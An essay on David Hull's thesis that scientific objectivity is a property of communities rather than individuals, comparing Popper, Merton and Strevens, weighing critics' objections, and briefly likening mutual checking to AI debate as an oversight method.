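# Objectivity as a property of scientific communities: Hull, Longino and oversight by adversarial scrutiny

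## What it means to say that a group is objective

Scientific objectivity, according to the American philosopher of biology David Hull, belongs first of all to communities of scientists. Hull (1988), in *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics*, wrote that the sort of objectivity peculiar to science "is a property of social groups, not isolated investigators". On this view scientists can be ambitious, partisan and attached to their own theories, and their community can still arrive at conclusions that nobody's ambition or attachment dictated. It can do so because of mutual checking: other researchers, who have their own reasons to find errors in a claim, test it. (Why they go to the trouble is a further matter, which Hull explained by their pursuit of credit.)

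People who supervise AI systems face the same question, because a supervisor who knows less than the system cannot check its answers directly. The supervisor may have to rely on a second system with an incentive to expose the first one's mistakes. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human or a weaker model. The hope is that this can produce a sound verdict even when neither system is impartial.

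### Three senses of the word

Philosophers use "objective" in many senses. John's *Objectivity in Science* reproduces a list of thirteen that Marianne Janack found in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* mostly discusses three: faithfulness to facts, freedom from value judgements, and freedom from personal bias.

A claim is faithful to the facts if it describes the world as it is, apart from anyone's point of view. This is hard to use as a working standard because nobody can compare a theory directly with the facts. An astronomer who tests Newton's laws against the movements of the planets has to assume how many planets there are, what they weigh and how far the atmosphere bends their light. If prediction and observation disagree, the error may be in any of these assumptions rather than in the laws.

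Freedom from value judgements means that moral and political values play no part when scientists gather evidence and accept hypotheses. The philosopher Richard Rudner objected in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so whoever accepts one must judge how bad a mistake would be. For example, some patients die of side effects if scientists call a dangerous drug safe, while others die untreated if they call a safe drug dangerous, and scientists cannot tell from the data which error is worse. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists could report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to accept it. Critics doubt that anyone can keep the two jobs apart, since values also enter earlier, for instance when a pathologist decides whether a doubtful tissue sample counts as cancerous.

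Freedom from personal bias is a less demanding standard, which a result meets if it does not depend on the preferences or experiences of whoever produced it. A warm day in Durham may feel hot to a local and cold to a visitor from Mexico, but both will read 21°C on the thermometer. A result might be free from bias because the scientists' reasoning was unbiased, or because a social process filtered out their biases afterwards.

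Hull's thesis concerns the social filter and freedom from personal bias. Here, a community is objective to the extent that its procedures can keep its members' individual biases from determining its conclusions. In John's terms, this is objectivity of a process, whereas faithfulness to facts is objectivity of a product. John cautions that an examiner who follows the marking guidelines exactly keeps her own opinions out of the marks, but the guidelines may still fail to identify able candidates. A scientific procedure has to help people represent the world well, and keeping out personal whim is only part of that.

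### The thesis as a claim about procedures

The thesis is that a community can be objective even if every member is biased, because its procedures can keep individual biases from determining its conclusions.

Hull allowed that individual scientists are objective to some extent, since they expect scrutiny and so have reason to test their work hard before they publish it. But he thought each of us is also "a prisoner of our own conceptual system", taking some things so much for granted that we never think to question them. He argued that science can correct itself without anyone escaping this condition. Self-correction requires other scientists with different perspectives and career interests, who may be just as biased in their own direction.

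Scientists seem to accept readily that individual scientists are partial. Lakens, in *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism*, describes interviews with scientists involved in the Apollo moon landing, which Ian Mitroff published in 1974. In the first round, all of them thought the idea of an objective, emotionally disinterested scientist was naive. One remarked that most of the scientists he knew had theories and were looking for data to support them. The interviews are good evidence that individuals are partial, but they do not show whether the group makes up for it.

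The eclipse expeditions of 1919 illustrate what a critic has to catch. The British astronomer Arthur Eddington and his colleagues wanted to measure how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Newtonian physics implied a shift of 0.87 seconds of arc at the Sun's edge (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree), and Einstein's general relativity implied about twice that. Eighteen photographs from one telescope in Brazil gave a shift of 0.86, almost exactly the Newtonian figure. Eddington set them aside because they were out of focus, which he thought was probably due to the Sun heating a mirror unevenly. As Strevens (2020) points out in *The Drive for Objectivity*, the value of the photographs as evidence depended on how the heat had affected them. If it had changed the scale of the images, the measurements could be misleadingly low, but if it had only blurred them, they still supported the Newtonian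 prediction. Eddington had no independent evidence either way, and Strevens attributes Eddington's choice to his delight in Einstein's theory and his wish to mend relations between British and German science after the war.

Eddington's belief about the mirror is a background assumption, meaning a belief, often unstated, that determines whether an observation counts as evidence for a hypothesis. A colleague who shared his hopes might have made the same assumption without noticing, but a defender of Newton would have asked for proof. This is the core of Hull's argument and also its weakest point, because the argument works only if the critics' blind spots differ from the author's. Hull thought that one's opponents were "liable to have different though equally unnoticed presuppositions", but that depends on who belongs to the community, and it could be false of some communities. If everybody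 in a field takes the same thing for granted, they can check each other's work rigorously and still leave the shared assumption unexamined. Helen Longino, whose account of objectivity differs from Hull's, made the criticism of background assumptions her central concern.

### Consensus, averaging and truth

A group's objectivity comes from scrutiny by people who doubt its claims, not from agreement among its members. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays, and other physicists at first confirmed it. Sceptical colleagues then went to watch the experiment and, as Lakens relates, concluded that the observers had deceived themselves. The early confirmations had only increased the number of people who were wrong, and the group became more objective only through the sceptics' visit. Agreement is even weaker evidence of objectivity where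 critics cannot speak. Soviet biologists who rejected genetics faced little contradiction at home after the authorities imprisoned Nikolai Vavilov, who had defended it and who died in prison.

A group can be objective even when its members disagree. When Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal shared the Nobel Prize in 1906, Golgi used his acceptance speech to attack Cajal's view that the brain consists of separate cells, and Cajal later accused Golgi of presenting distorted images. Strevens tells the story to show how scientists use objectivity as a standard for criticizing each other. The two men reached no consensus, but each man's drawings were scrutinized by a hostile expert.

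Averaging is a different way for a group to do better than its members, and it doesn't require them to check each other's judgments. Suppose a hundred visitors to a fair guess the weight of an ox without conferring. If their errors are independent and lean neither high nor low, the errors mostly cancel. The typical error of the average is the typical error of one guess divided by the square root of the number of guessers, so here it is a tenth as large. Now suppose a notice beside the pen overstates the weight and raises every guess by fifty kilograms. The average also rises by fifty kilograms, however many people guess. A visitor who asks where the notice's figure came from can get that error corrected. Mutual checking can therefore remove an error that averaging cannot, provided somebody thinks to ask. It also requires more of the group, since a critic has to know something about oxen.

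Group objectivity is also distinct from truth. Astronomers in Galileo's day knew that if the Earth went round the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift against the farther ones over the year, but the shift was too small for their instruments to detect. A community of astronomers who checked each other scrupulously could therefore have concluded that the Earth stood still. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, even claimed that the Church had better arguments than Galileo by the standards of the time. Conversely, Eddington's reasoning was partial, but later measurements bore out the theory he favoured.

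Group objectivity matters, even though an objective group can be wrong and a biased person right, because people can inspect and improve a procedure while the truth is still in doubt. John requires any account of objectivity to give people a standard for assessing and changing what they do. The rule "let someone who expects you to be wrong see your data" gives them such a standard, but "believe what is true" does not.

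### Popper and Merton

Karl Popper attributed objectivity to the group rather than the person more than forty years before Hull did, in chapter 23 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. In the passage, which idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016) quotes, Popper said that objectivity comes from "the friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists", not from the efforts of individual scientists to be objective. He described this objectivity as the inter-subjectivity of scientific method.

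Popper identified two features that give this method its public character. The first is something close to free criticism. A scientist may be sure that his theory is unassailable, but his certainty will only provoke his competitors, and authority does little to deter them. The second is that scientists avoid talking at cross-purposes by letting experience settle their disputes. This experience must be public, which Popper defined as repeatable by everybody who takes the trouble.

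Popper's account has two problems. Eddington's photographs were fully public, but they settled the matter only with the help of an assumption about a mirror, so experience is a less impartial arbiter than Popper suggested. Popper's definition also concerns what people *can* repeat, but most scientists are usually busy with their own work. He mentions the competitors' combative attitude but does not explain what they stand to gain from checking, which is what Hull set out to explain.

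In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) named four norms of science as an institution. Universalism requires scientists to judge claims by impersonal criteria, regardless of the claimant's race, nationality or religion. Under "communism", findings belong to the community, discoverers keep only recognition and esteem, and secrecy is a breach of duty. The other two norms, disinterestedness and organised scepticism, bear most directly on group objectivity.

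Merton meant disinterestedness as a feature of the institution of science, not a trait of individual scientists, as Hillmert (2021) stresses in *Normative Structure of Social Science*. Lakens explains that scientists may be as passionate as they like, but they answer to peers who will check their work, and only claims made as if without passion survive the checking. Organised scepticism is the practice of suspending judgement and examining beliefs by empirical and logical criteria. Merton called it "both a methodological and an institutional mandate", in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Organized ! Scepticism !! 2019 !!!*. It is "organised" because doubt is a standing duty of the community, so individual members don't have to doubt their own ideas.

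Merton knew that scientists compete. He noted their quarrels over priority and spoke of a "competitive cooperation", a phrase very close to Popper's. But he held that the norms bind scientists because scientists believe them right and good, and that they internalize them through example and the threat of sanctions. It is doubtful how far such belief governs conduct. In a survey of American scientists by Anderson and colleagues, published in 2007 and described by Lakens, respondents endorsed Merton's norms, admitted that they did not always follow them, and thought that other scientists followed them even less. Hull's version of the thesis is less vulnerable to such findings, because he expected scientists to follow the rules mostly where it served their interests.

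### Objectivity in the published record

Strevens instead locates objectivity in the official publications of science. He accepts that scientists' private reasoning is thoroughly subjective. He argues that science is special because of a convention, part of what he calls the iron rule, that authors must remove everything subjective from their journal articles and conference papers. This "sterilization", as he calls it, leaves observations, statements of theory and derivations that connect the two.

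In the eclipse paper, Eddington and his co-authors reported all eighteen Brazilian photographs and the awkward result of 0.86 arcseconds. They said they gave these images much less weight, but they didn't argue that the scale had changed, because they had no argument that went beyond opinion. The paper is therefore weak as persuasion but excellent as an archive, since a reader who thinks the mirror only blurred the images can use the same numbers to draw a conclusion less favorable to Einstein. Strevens expects such readers to differ at first and to converge as evidence accumulates, until one theory explains the record best on almost any starting assumptions.

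Strevens and Hull differ on whether a paper that nobody reads can be objective. If its author has sterilised it properly, it is objective by Strevens's standard, but not yet by Hull's, because it has not entered the process of scrutiny that would make it so. An episode that Strevens recounts supports Hull. From 1885 the Vermont farmer Wilson Bentley photographed thousands of snowflakes, nearly all of them perfectly symmetrical. The German meteorologist Gustav Hellmann and his collaborator Richard Neuhauss took their own pictures, found perfect symmetry extremely rare, and accused Bentley of retouching his images, in places with a knife. The physicist Ken Libbrecht, a modern snowflake photographer, estimates that about one flake in a thousand is perfectly six-sided. Although a photograph seems an ideal sterile record, the camera did not keep Bentley's taste out of his, and it took rivals with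 their own camera to point this out.

Still, the two views are more complementary than opposed. Critics cannot check what an author has not written down, so a convention that forces authors to publish unwelcome numbers gives critics more to check. The same convention can also hinder them. Readers of the eclipse paper could see that Eddington had discounted the Brazilian photographs, but they could not dispute his reasons for trusting one guess about the mirror over another, because he had left them out. Scientists have to criticize such assumptions elsewhere, in lab meetings or informal conversation, where the iron rule does not apply.

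## Hull's mechanism: credit, use and mutual checking

Checking someone else's work takes time that a scientist could spend on her own. According to Hull, scientists do it in pursuit of credit, and the community's self-correction is a by-product. Philosophers call this an invisible-hand explanation, one that presents a good collective outcome as the unintended result of people pursuing other ends. The phrase comes from the economist Adam Smith, who remarked that butchers and bakers provide our dinner out of self-interest, not kindness.

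Hull wanted to explain why scientists keep so closely to the rules of their profession. He cited William Raub, an official at the US National Institutes of Health, who told a meeting in 1985 that the institutes had detected only fifty cases of serious fraud in 20,000 projects over five years, or one in 400. Hull conceded that scientists might simply be very good at hiding fraud. But he thought that other professions police themselves far worse, although their members hear the same appeals to duty. In *Why Scientists Behave Scientifically*, Hull (1996) gave the example of physicians who own their CAT scanners and order twice as many scans for their patients as other physicians do. He thought scientists behave better because honest work is usually in their own interest.

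### Credit, support and use

According to Hull, the worst thing one scientist can do to another is to ignore her work, and the best is to build on it and acknowledge her. Using it without acknowledgement falls in between. The credit that matters most to scientists is therefore the use others make of their results.

The first scientist to publish a finding gets all the credit for it, even if several others were close to making it. In *Why Scientists Behave Scientifically* Hull traced this convention to the seventeenth century, when it arose to make scientists publish discoveries they would rather have kept to themselves for a while. Today it makes them rush to publish. The need to cite other people restrains this rush, because a scientist who wants colleagues to accept a new claim has to show that it rests on work they already trust. Citing that work gains her support but makes her claim look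 less original. If a chemist presents a new catalyst as a small step beyond a well-known colleague's theory, her readers will more readily believe that the catalyst works, but they will give the colleague part of the credit.

How a scientist makes this trade-off depends on whom she might cite. She gains nothing by leaving out a famous author, because everyone whose opinion matters already knows whose idea it was. A supervisor is more tempted to leave out a graduate student, whose support is worth little in the short run. But students are likely to pass the supervisor's ideas on to the next generation, so the supervisor has a reason to want them to succeed.

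Hull thought that scientists mostly do not test the findings they rely on, and that science would be extremely slow if they did. They tend to accept findings that support their own research without testing them, and to trust authors known for careful work. They test a finding if it threatens their research, or if their own experiments start to go wrong and they have to search for the cause. Citations then help them trace the error to its author. Scientists get very little credit for repeating an experiment, but they do get credit for discovering a mistake, especially in a fashionable field.

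### Allies, students and rivals

Hull took two of his central ideas from evolutionary biology. One is based on inclusive fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives that carry copies of the same genes. Inclusive fitness helps to explain why sterile ants work for their colony. Hull's counterpart for science is conceptual inclusive fitness, the extent to which other people adopt a scientist's ideas and credit them to that scientist, either directly or through allies and students. He claimed that scientists tend to act in ways that increase it, whether or not they are aware of doing so.

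The other idea is the deme, which in biology is a local population whose members breed with one another. Hull used the word for a small, short-lived research group that develops and promotes a shared set of views. Scientists form demes because few of them have all the skills their problems require. One may be good at mathematics but poor at experiments, while another produces clean data and trusts colleagues to get the mathematics right. Hull said that this kind of cooperation is "behaviorally indistinguishable from mutual exploitation". Most demes break up before outsiders notice them, but a few produce something that other groups feel they must adopt or refute.

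Hull expected scientists within a deme to trust one another and do little checking. He could not conceive of worse advice than some commentators' call for scientists to verify everything in any paper that bears their name, because this would defeat the purpose of pooling skills. A scientist who comes to doubt a colleague should stop working with him. Members of a deme do criticize one another's drafts, but after publication the severe testing comes from other groups. The author's allies have usually built on her claim and would suffer most if it failed, whereas her opponents would lose nothing and are therefore freer to test it hard. Hull therefore thought factions help science, and he expected ideas to change fastest where scientists divide into competing groups.

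Hull presented all this as part of a general theory of selection that covers genes, immune reactions and ideas. The theory distinguishes "replicators", which pass on their structure in copies, from "interactors", whose interactions with their surroundings determine which replicators spread. In science, ideas are the replicators and scientists are the interactors. In *Are Scientists Agents in Scientific Change?*, a 1988 commentary on Hull's paper, the psychologist Heyes objected that scientists do not fit this role. She argued that ideas do not produce scientists as genes produce organisms, and that ideas do not usually succeed because the scientists who reject them die or leave the profession. Her objection may well be right, but the thesis about objectivity does not depend on the biology. According to *Nature and history* (Bouterse 2016), Grantham argued that Hull's social explanations,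 especially those that rely on demes, are to some extent independent of his theory of selection.

### Why lying costs more than stealing

Hull distinguished two ways scientists break the rules. "Lying" is publishing faulty work, whether the author made up the data or was merely careless, and "stealing" is taking credit for someone else's work. His definition of lying is unusually wide because there is no clear boundary between error, sloppiness and fraud. If a scientist spills coffee on a dish of microbes and kills them, nobody will object when she leaves that dish out of her results. It is less clear whether she may leave one out because the culture was old. Gregor Mendel's data on heredity fit his theory better than they should, and Hull doubted that anyone will ever know whether Mendel adjusted the figures or unconsciously sorted borderline cases as he expected them to fall.

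Hull claimed that scientists punish lying much more severely than stealing, and that lying is much rarer as a result. A stolen result is as useful as a correctly credited one, so the theft harms only the person who did the work, while a false result harms everyone who builds on it. Hull added that widespread stealing would endanger the whole system, presumably because scientists could no longer count on credit for their discoveries.

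Hull's example was Cyril Burt, a British psychologist who studied how far intelligence is hereditary. In Hull's telling, other scientists were not especially concerned while they thought Burt had only taken credit for his assistants' work. They became anxious when it began to appear that he had invented both the assistants and their research, because much of their own published work relied on his results.

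Heyes disputed this history. The debate began in 1974, when Leon Kamin pointed out that nobody could have calculated Burt's correlations correctly from any genuine data. Two years later Oliver Gillie reported that Burt's assistants either had not existed or had not been where the research required them to be. So psychologists could never reasonably have thought that Burt had merely stolen good data. The conduct of those who relied on him is an even bigger problem for Hull's account. Arthur Jensen and several other psychologists who had used Burt's work seem to have been in a position to know its faults long before anyone else, yet they did not warn others, and Jensen attributed the faults to carelessness. Meanwhile, researchers whom Burt had not harmed kept investigating whether he had cheated or blundered. They would have had no reason to care which it was if scientists punished faulty work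 only for the damage it does.

The Burt case therefore counts against the idea that people who use a false result will turn against its author, since they may have too much at stake. But it fits Hull's view that severe testing comes from opponents, because Kamin was a critic of the hereditary theory that Burt's figures supported.

### The argument in four premises

Hull did not number the steps of his argument, but it comes to something like this:

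1. Scientists want credit, and they get it mainly when others use their work or when they expose a rival's mistake. This premise depends on credit that tracks use. If scientists can earn as much by publishing results that nobody could build on, they have less to fear from error.
2. Scientists need one another's results, so a false result damages the work of those who rely on it and gives them a reason to find the fault. This depends on real interdependence.
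3. Some of the people who have a reason to find the fault do not share the bias that caused it. This depends on differing biases within the community.
4. When these people test the claim, the outcome depends on how the world is and not on what anyone hopes. This depends on tests that the world can decide.

On this argument, the community tends to discover and drop claims that its members accepted because of somebody's bias, even if no member is trying to bring this about. The premises support only a tendency. They don't settle how reliable a group of biased checkers becomes as it grows, which is a question of arithmetic.

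An invented case illustrates the four premises. Marsh, a biochemist, believes that a certain blood protein causes a kidney disease. His group publishes an assay, a laboratory test that measures how much of the protein a blood sample contains. The group doesn't know that freezing a sample makes the assay read 40 per cent too high. Patients' samples arrive frozen from distant hospitals, while the group tests healthy volunteers' blood fresh. Everyone actually has 100 units of the protein, but the patients' samples read 140 and the volunteers' read 100, so Marsh reports that patients have more of it, as he expected.

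Ferrer leads a rival deme that blames the disease on a virus. She accepts Marsh's measurements, since a virus might raise the protein too, and her group spends a year using the assay to develop a screening test. Her laboratory freezes all its samples, and the test is useless because patients and healthy people alike score 140. Ferrer goes back to Marsh's paper and notices that he handled the two sets of samples differently. She splits some fresh samples in half and freezes one half of each. The fresh halves score 100 and the frozen halves 140. She publishes the result, and other laboratories stop using the assay on frozen blood. Ferrer wanted to explain her wasted year and to beat Marsh, but she has also removed the effect of Marsh's hopes from what the field believes.

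Now suppose that credit does not depend on whether other scientists use the work. Universities hire and promote people by the number of papers they publish, and journal editors are not interested in corrections. Ferrer drops the screening test and starts a project she can publish quickly. Marsh keeps his reputation, and the next group to try the assay also loses a year.

Or suppose the laboratories don't really depend on one another. Dozens of papers cite Marsh's finding in their introductions, but nobody runs the assay. No project fails, so nobody has a reason to look for a fault, but Marsh's citations accumulate just as before.

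The error also survives if the two groups share the relevant bias. Suppose everyone in the field tests patients' blood frozen and volunteers' blood fresh, because that is how the samples arrive. Ferrer also gets 140 and 100, and her screening test seems to work. She disagrees with Marsh about the cause of the disease but shares the background assumption about freezing, so their rivalry does not lead her to question it.

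Finally, suppose that no test can settle the matter. The disease died out twenty years ago, and the only samples from patients have been frozen ever since. Freezing distorts the reading only after many years, and nobody stored healthy blood at the time for comparison. Ferrer suspects that freezing caused the result, while Marsh insists that the patients had more protein. Neither can get the blood needed to find out, so their colleagues will probably side with whichever of them they trust more.

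### Do scientists want credit?

Heyes doubted that Hull could know what scientists want. His evidence came largely from disputes among systematists, the biologists who classify organisms, and she thought they were an odd sample of scientists. They do not conduct experiments in the usual sense, and their rules for naming species stress priority, so their work may foster an unusual desire for credit. Historical records also over-represent scientists who won recognition, and winning it may have made them want it.

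She suggested that scientists might simply want others to use their ideas, with or without their names attached. This would suit Hull's analogy better, since a gene carries no label showing which organism once had it. It would also make citation less puzzling, because someone who craves credit has no obvious reason to give it to others. Hull's explanation for citation was that authors give credit to gain support. He also ranked acknowledged use above unacknowledged use, whereas a scientist who wanted only use would be equally happy with either. Bitter quarrels over priority suggest that many scientists want the credit too.

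Heyes was right that it would take a large and careful study to separate scientists' desire for credit from their desire to see their ideas used, but mutual checking does not depend on which desire drives them. Scientists who care only about the use of their ideas still have a motive to discredit competing ideas, and they still lose time when they build on a false result.

Wray (2000), in *Invisible Hands and the Success of Science*, made a different complaint about motives. The traditional explanation of science's success is that scientists aim at knowledge, and Wray thought Hull had given too little reason to play it down. Hull had argued that priority disputes would be rare or non-existent if scientists cared mainly about the good of science. Wray replied that such disputes are atypical, since many scientists publish too little to get into one. Of 238 chemists in one sample, 7.5 per cent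 published nothing in the ten years after their doctorates, and another 11 per cent published a single article.

Wray also cited Merton's study of 264 discoveries that more than one scientist had made independently. Among those from before 1700, 92 per cent led to a dispute over priority. The share fell to 72 per cent in the eighteenth century and to 33 per cent in the first half of the twentieth. Merton doubted that egotism explained even these disputes. Often the discoverers were modest or took no part, and bystanders with little to gain argued on their behalf because they wanted fair play.

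Merton's bystanders are the best evidence here that scientists care about more than themselves. The falling percentages are weaker evidence, because the desire for credit could have stayed as strong while the rules for awarding it became clearer. Wray himself mentions that journals began to print the date they received each manuscript, which would prevent many disputes. Similarly, a chemist who publishes nothing may still want credit as much as anyone else.

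Hull anticipated some of Wray's criticism. According to Wray, Hull (1997), in *What's Wrong with Invisible-Hand Explanations?*, said that such explanations do not require self-interest to be the only motive. They require only that the goals of individual scientists and the good of science be independent enough to conflict. If every scientist wanted only the good of science, there would be nothing for an invisible hand to explain. Priority disputes are enough to meet this requirement, even if they are uncommon. The premise that scientists want credit therefore survives Wray's criticism, though it explains less of science's success than Hull supposed. Scientists can also love the truth without weakening the thesis of group objectivity, unless mutual checking depends on that love.

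### Do users expose errors?

Uygun Tunc and Pritchard, in *Can economic approaches to science do away with epistemic virtue?*, argue that Hull's mechanism does stop working. They dispute a remark in Hull's 1997 paper that selfish motives tend to have the same effect in science as altruistic ones. They reply that defenders of the invisible hand have looked only at the most successful science. The same system of rewards has also produced many findings that other scientists cannot reproduce. A researcher can often gain credit fastest by publishing striking results from small or flexible studies, and she may have moved on before anyone discovers that the results were wrong.

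They also point to research in which citation counts could not distinguish studies that replicated from studies that failed to. This damages Hull's account, but it does not show that use fails to expose errors. An author can cite a paper without depending on it, as in the version of the invented case where nobody runs Marsh's assay. The research does show that citations are a poor measure of the kind of use Hull had in mind. If universities and funders reward citations, credit no longer tracks use as the mechanism requires.

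The motives of individual scientists then matter after all. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard imagine a researcher who cares about the truth and finds that every available method is unreliable. She will suspend judgement or try to develop a better method, whereas a researcher who cares only about credit will publish whatever the journals accept. In a field with sound methods and high standards, it would be hard to tell a scientist who loves truth but is also ambitious from one who loves truth alone. They add that careful peer review and data sharing help everybody but seldom benefit the person who does the work. Ferrer could find Marsh's mistake only because Marsh had described how he handled his samples, and he might have left that out if he had been selfish. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard conclude that science needs a significant proportion of its members to value truth for its own sake, partly because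 somebody has to maintain and reform the rules by which scientists earn credit.

Hull himself saw part of this danger. In his 1988 paper he called biomedical research "the best example of science at its worst", because competition had become so fierce, and so many people were involved, that the traditional mechanisms might be breaking down. In *Why Scientists Behave Scientifically* he wrote that the system "works only when individual and group interest coincide", and he expected more financial impropriety as scientists found ways to make money from their discoveries. The premise about interdependence is therefore true of some fields at some times. It is most plausible where one laboratory's experiment will visibly fail if another laboratory's result is wrong.

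### Do the checkers differ, and can the world decide?

The weakest premise is still that scientists' biases differ. Hull writes in *Science as a Process*, in a passage Wray quotes, that the goal of science is within reach provided "different scientists have different biases". But competition between demes makes their biases likely to differ only on the matters over which they compete.

Hull did discuss one bias that nearly everybody might share. He wrote that scientists raised in a sexist society should perhaps be unable to notice its sexism, yet they do notice it and sometimes overcome it. He thought they could do this because their career interests conflict. But he did not explain why such a conflict should lead anyone to question a prejudice that suits all the competitors. The premise therefore remains a condition that a community may or may not meet.

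Bouterse reports Aharon Kantorovich's objection to the premise about tests. Hull's mechanism could operate in any community of experts who produce ideas and use one another's. Medieval theologians wanted recognition, built on each other's writings and belonged to rival schools. They too would have had winners and losers, but the winners' opinions need not have been closer to the truth about God, since political and cultural circumstances might have selected them.

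Hull could accept this because he stated his assumptions openly. He assumed that scientists are curious and want credit, that the world has regularities, and that scientists can check their claims against it. A community whose members cannot check their claims may still prevent any one member's preferences from prevailing, but it has no particular reason to trust the result. Even in the sciences, checking is imperfect. Hull noted that scientists test only a small fraction of a theory's implications, and that a good theory may fail because the first observations happen to be among the few that go against it. A bad theory can succeed through the same kind of luck. The assumption that scientists can check their claims is reasonable for assays but doubtful for questions where competing schools cannot agree on what would count as a test.

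### Invisible hand or hidden hand?

Wray also objected to the claim that nobody intends the good result. The philosopher Robert Nozick contrasted invisible-hand explanations with hidden-hand ones, which show that apparently unconnected facts are the product of someone's design. Wray argued that science owes part of its success to a hidden hand, because scientists designed many of its institutions to limit bias.

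His main example is the Royal Society of London in the seventeenth century. Thomas Sprat wrote in his 1667 history of the Society that it admitted men of different religions, countries and professions to found "a Philosophy of Mankind" and not an English or a Popish one. Members also carried out experiments in front of witnesses. Sprat explained that the witnesses had no hand in making the experiment, so self-love would not persuade them to report it falsely. He admitted that most of the members were gentlemen, so the practice fell short of the ideal. Still, the founders understood that people with different backgrounds are more likely to detect one another's biases, and they acted on this three centuries before Hull wrote. This partly repairs Hull's weakest premise, because an institution can recruit critics with different backgrounds even where competition would not have produced them.

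Hull describes one design for organizing science that failed. The French Academy at first tried to have its members work together in relative anonymity for the general good. It gave this up, and under its revised constitution of 1699 each member was to enrich the Academy by his discoveries "and improve himself at the same time". Hull took this as evidence that appeals to the common good are never powerful enough by themselves. He admitted that there might be dozens of other ways to organize science, most of them untried.

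The French experience shows that planners who ignore self-interest may fail, which is compatible with Wray's claim that planning matters. By 1997, as Wray acknowledges, Hull had accepted that the institutions of science are partly designed. He still denied that the designers' good intentions could explain the success of science. Yet his own account of the priority rule, as a convention that arose to force scientists to publish, sounds much like a hidden-hand explanation. He ended *Why Scientists Behave Scientifically* with a maxim from the *Federalist Papers*, the essays that defended the proposed American constitution, that the best security for people's fidelity is "to make interest coincide with duty".

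## Hull's evidence from the disputes among systematists

In his 1988 paper, Hull did not try to settle the empirical question of whether scientists' interests coincide with their duties. He called the paper a sketch with a "promissory note" attached, and gave his data in the book *Science as a Process*, published the same year. He took Darwin's work as his standard of evidence. Others had suggested that species evolve, but Darwin supplied masses of data and worked through the awkward cases, such as sterile insects. One of Hull's awkward cases was the scientist who gives credit to a close competitor. He looked for evidence mainly in systematics, where rival schools were fighting over the purpose of classification.

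### Pheneticists, cladists and their observer

Pheneticists, also known as numerical taxonomists, wanted to record as many characteristics of each organism as possible and have a computer group them by overall similarity. Cladists wanted to group organisms by descent alone, so that two species belong together if they share a more recent common ancestor with each other than with a third. A crocodile looks much more like a lizard than like a bird, and a count of similarities may well group it with the lizard. But crocodiles share a more recent ancestor with birds than with lizards, so a cladist groups them with birds. Cladists look for features that first arose in that shared ancestor and disregard features, such as scales, that all three animals inherited from an earlier one. Pheneticists objected that ancestry can't be observed in the way that similarity can be measured. An older school,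 which included Ernst Mayr and G. G. Simpson, wanted classifications to reflect both ancestry and similarity.

Hull entered the dispute in April 1973, when Bert Rowell, the editor of the journal *Systematic Zoology*, asked him to referee a manuscript. In it Gareth Nelson complained about how authorities such as Simpson and Mayr had treated Leon Croizat, who studied the geography of plants and animals. Hull decided to ask Nelson's kind of question about science in general, namely how much reason and evidence count and how much power and prestige do. He began with a group of pheneticists at the University of Kansas, went to meetings, became involved in the professional societies and refereed papers. He then realised that Nelson had unintentionally started a new school, the cladists, and studied them too. The work took fifteen years. The book's appendices include interviews, citation counts,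 lists of the journal's editors and the society's presidents, and personality profiles of three systematists.

An outsider who read only the journals would have missed most of this. But Hull also became part of what he was studying. In 1979, in the middle of his research, he published "The Limits of Cladism" in *Systematic Zoology* (listed in Wilkins's bibliography in *David Hull's philosophy*, 2010). The systematists he studied could also read what he wrote about them.

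### Did the journal favour one side?

Many systematists believed that the journal *Systematic Zoology* had favoured certain approaches at certain periods. Hull tested this belief in "Thirty-One Years of *Systematic Zoology*" (1983). According to Myers, in *Social Construction in Two Biologists' Articles*, Hull used a kind of editorial record that earlier researchers had been unable to see, and found no evidence for the belief.

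The suspicions alone were weak evidence. Myers says that almost every researcher he interviewed had a story about an unfair referee, and that science has no equivalent of a videotape replay to show whether the referee was right. Hull improved on such stories by using the journal's own records. The implications of his finding for group objectivity are less clear, because a journal can be fair even when its referees are not.

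Suppose cladist referees recommend 80 per cent of cladist manuscripts and 40 per cent of phenetic ones, and pheneticist referees do the reverse. The editor sends every manuscript to one referee from each camp and tosses a coin when they disagree. Each camp then gets 60 per cent of its manuscripts accepted. Anyone who looked only at acceptance rates would find no bias, although every referee is biased. This would be excellent evidence for Hull's thesis, since the editor's procedure would have kept the referees' bias from deciding the outcome. If the editor consulted only cladists, the acceptance rates would be 80 per cent for cladist manuscripts and 40 per cent for phenetic ones.

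If the referees were impartial, acceptance rates would again be equal, but the journal's procedures would have had no bias to contain. A finding that the journal was fair therefore supports Hull's thesis only if the referees were partial. To tell these two cases apart, one has to compare how each referee treated allies and opponents, as well as what the journal published.

Comparing allies with opponents requires sorting people into camps, which was not easy in systematics. Robert Sokal was a leading pheneticist, but in 1965 he and Joseph Camin published a method for working out the branching order of evolution, a cladist's problem. Cladists used computers and numerical methods of the kind that pheneticists had championed. Professional loyalty also does not always follow doctrine. Wilkins recalls that Hull and the philosopher Michael Ruse were close friends and promoted each other's work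 although they disagreed on crucial issues.

Errors in classifying referees by camp make favouritism look smaller than it is. If a fifth of the referees on each side in the invented example are misclassified, the apparent cladists will recommend 72 per cent of cladist manuscripts and the apparent pheneticists 48 per cent, so a real gap of 40 percentage points will appear as 24. Small samples are also a problem, because with forty manuscripts from each camp, a difference between acceptance rates of 50 and 60 per cent could easily be due to chance.

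Referees can also hold back a rival school without rejecting its papers. Myers followed articles by two biologists, David Bloch and David Crews, each of which went through four reviews before a journal accepted it. The authors generally started with large claims about the importance of their findings, and the reviewers wanted smaller claims that fitted what the field already accepted. If a pheneticist made a cladist reduce a general argument to a description of one beetle family and then recommended publication, a count of recommendations would include the review as favorable.

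### Did older scientists resist Darwin?

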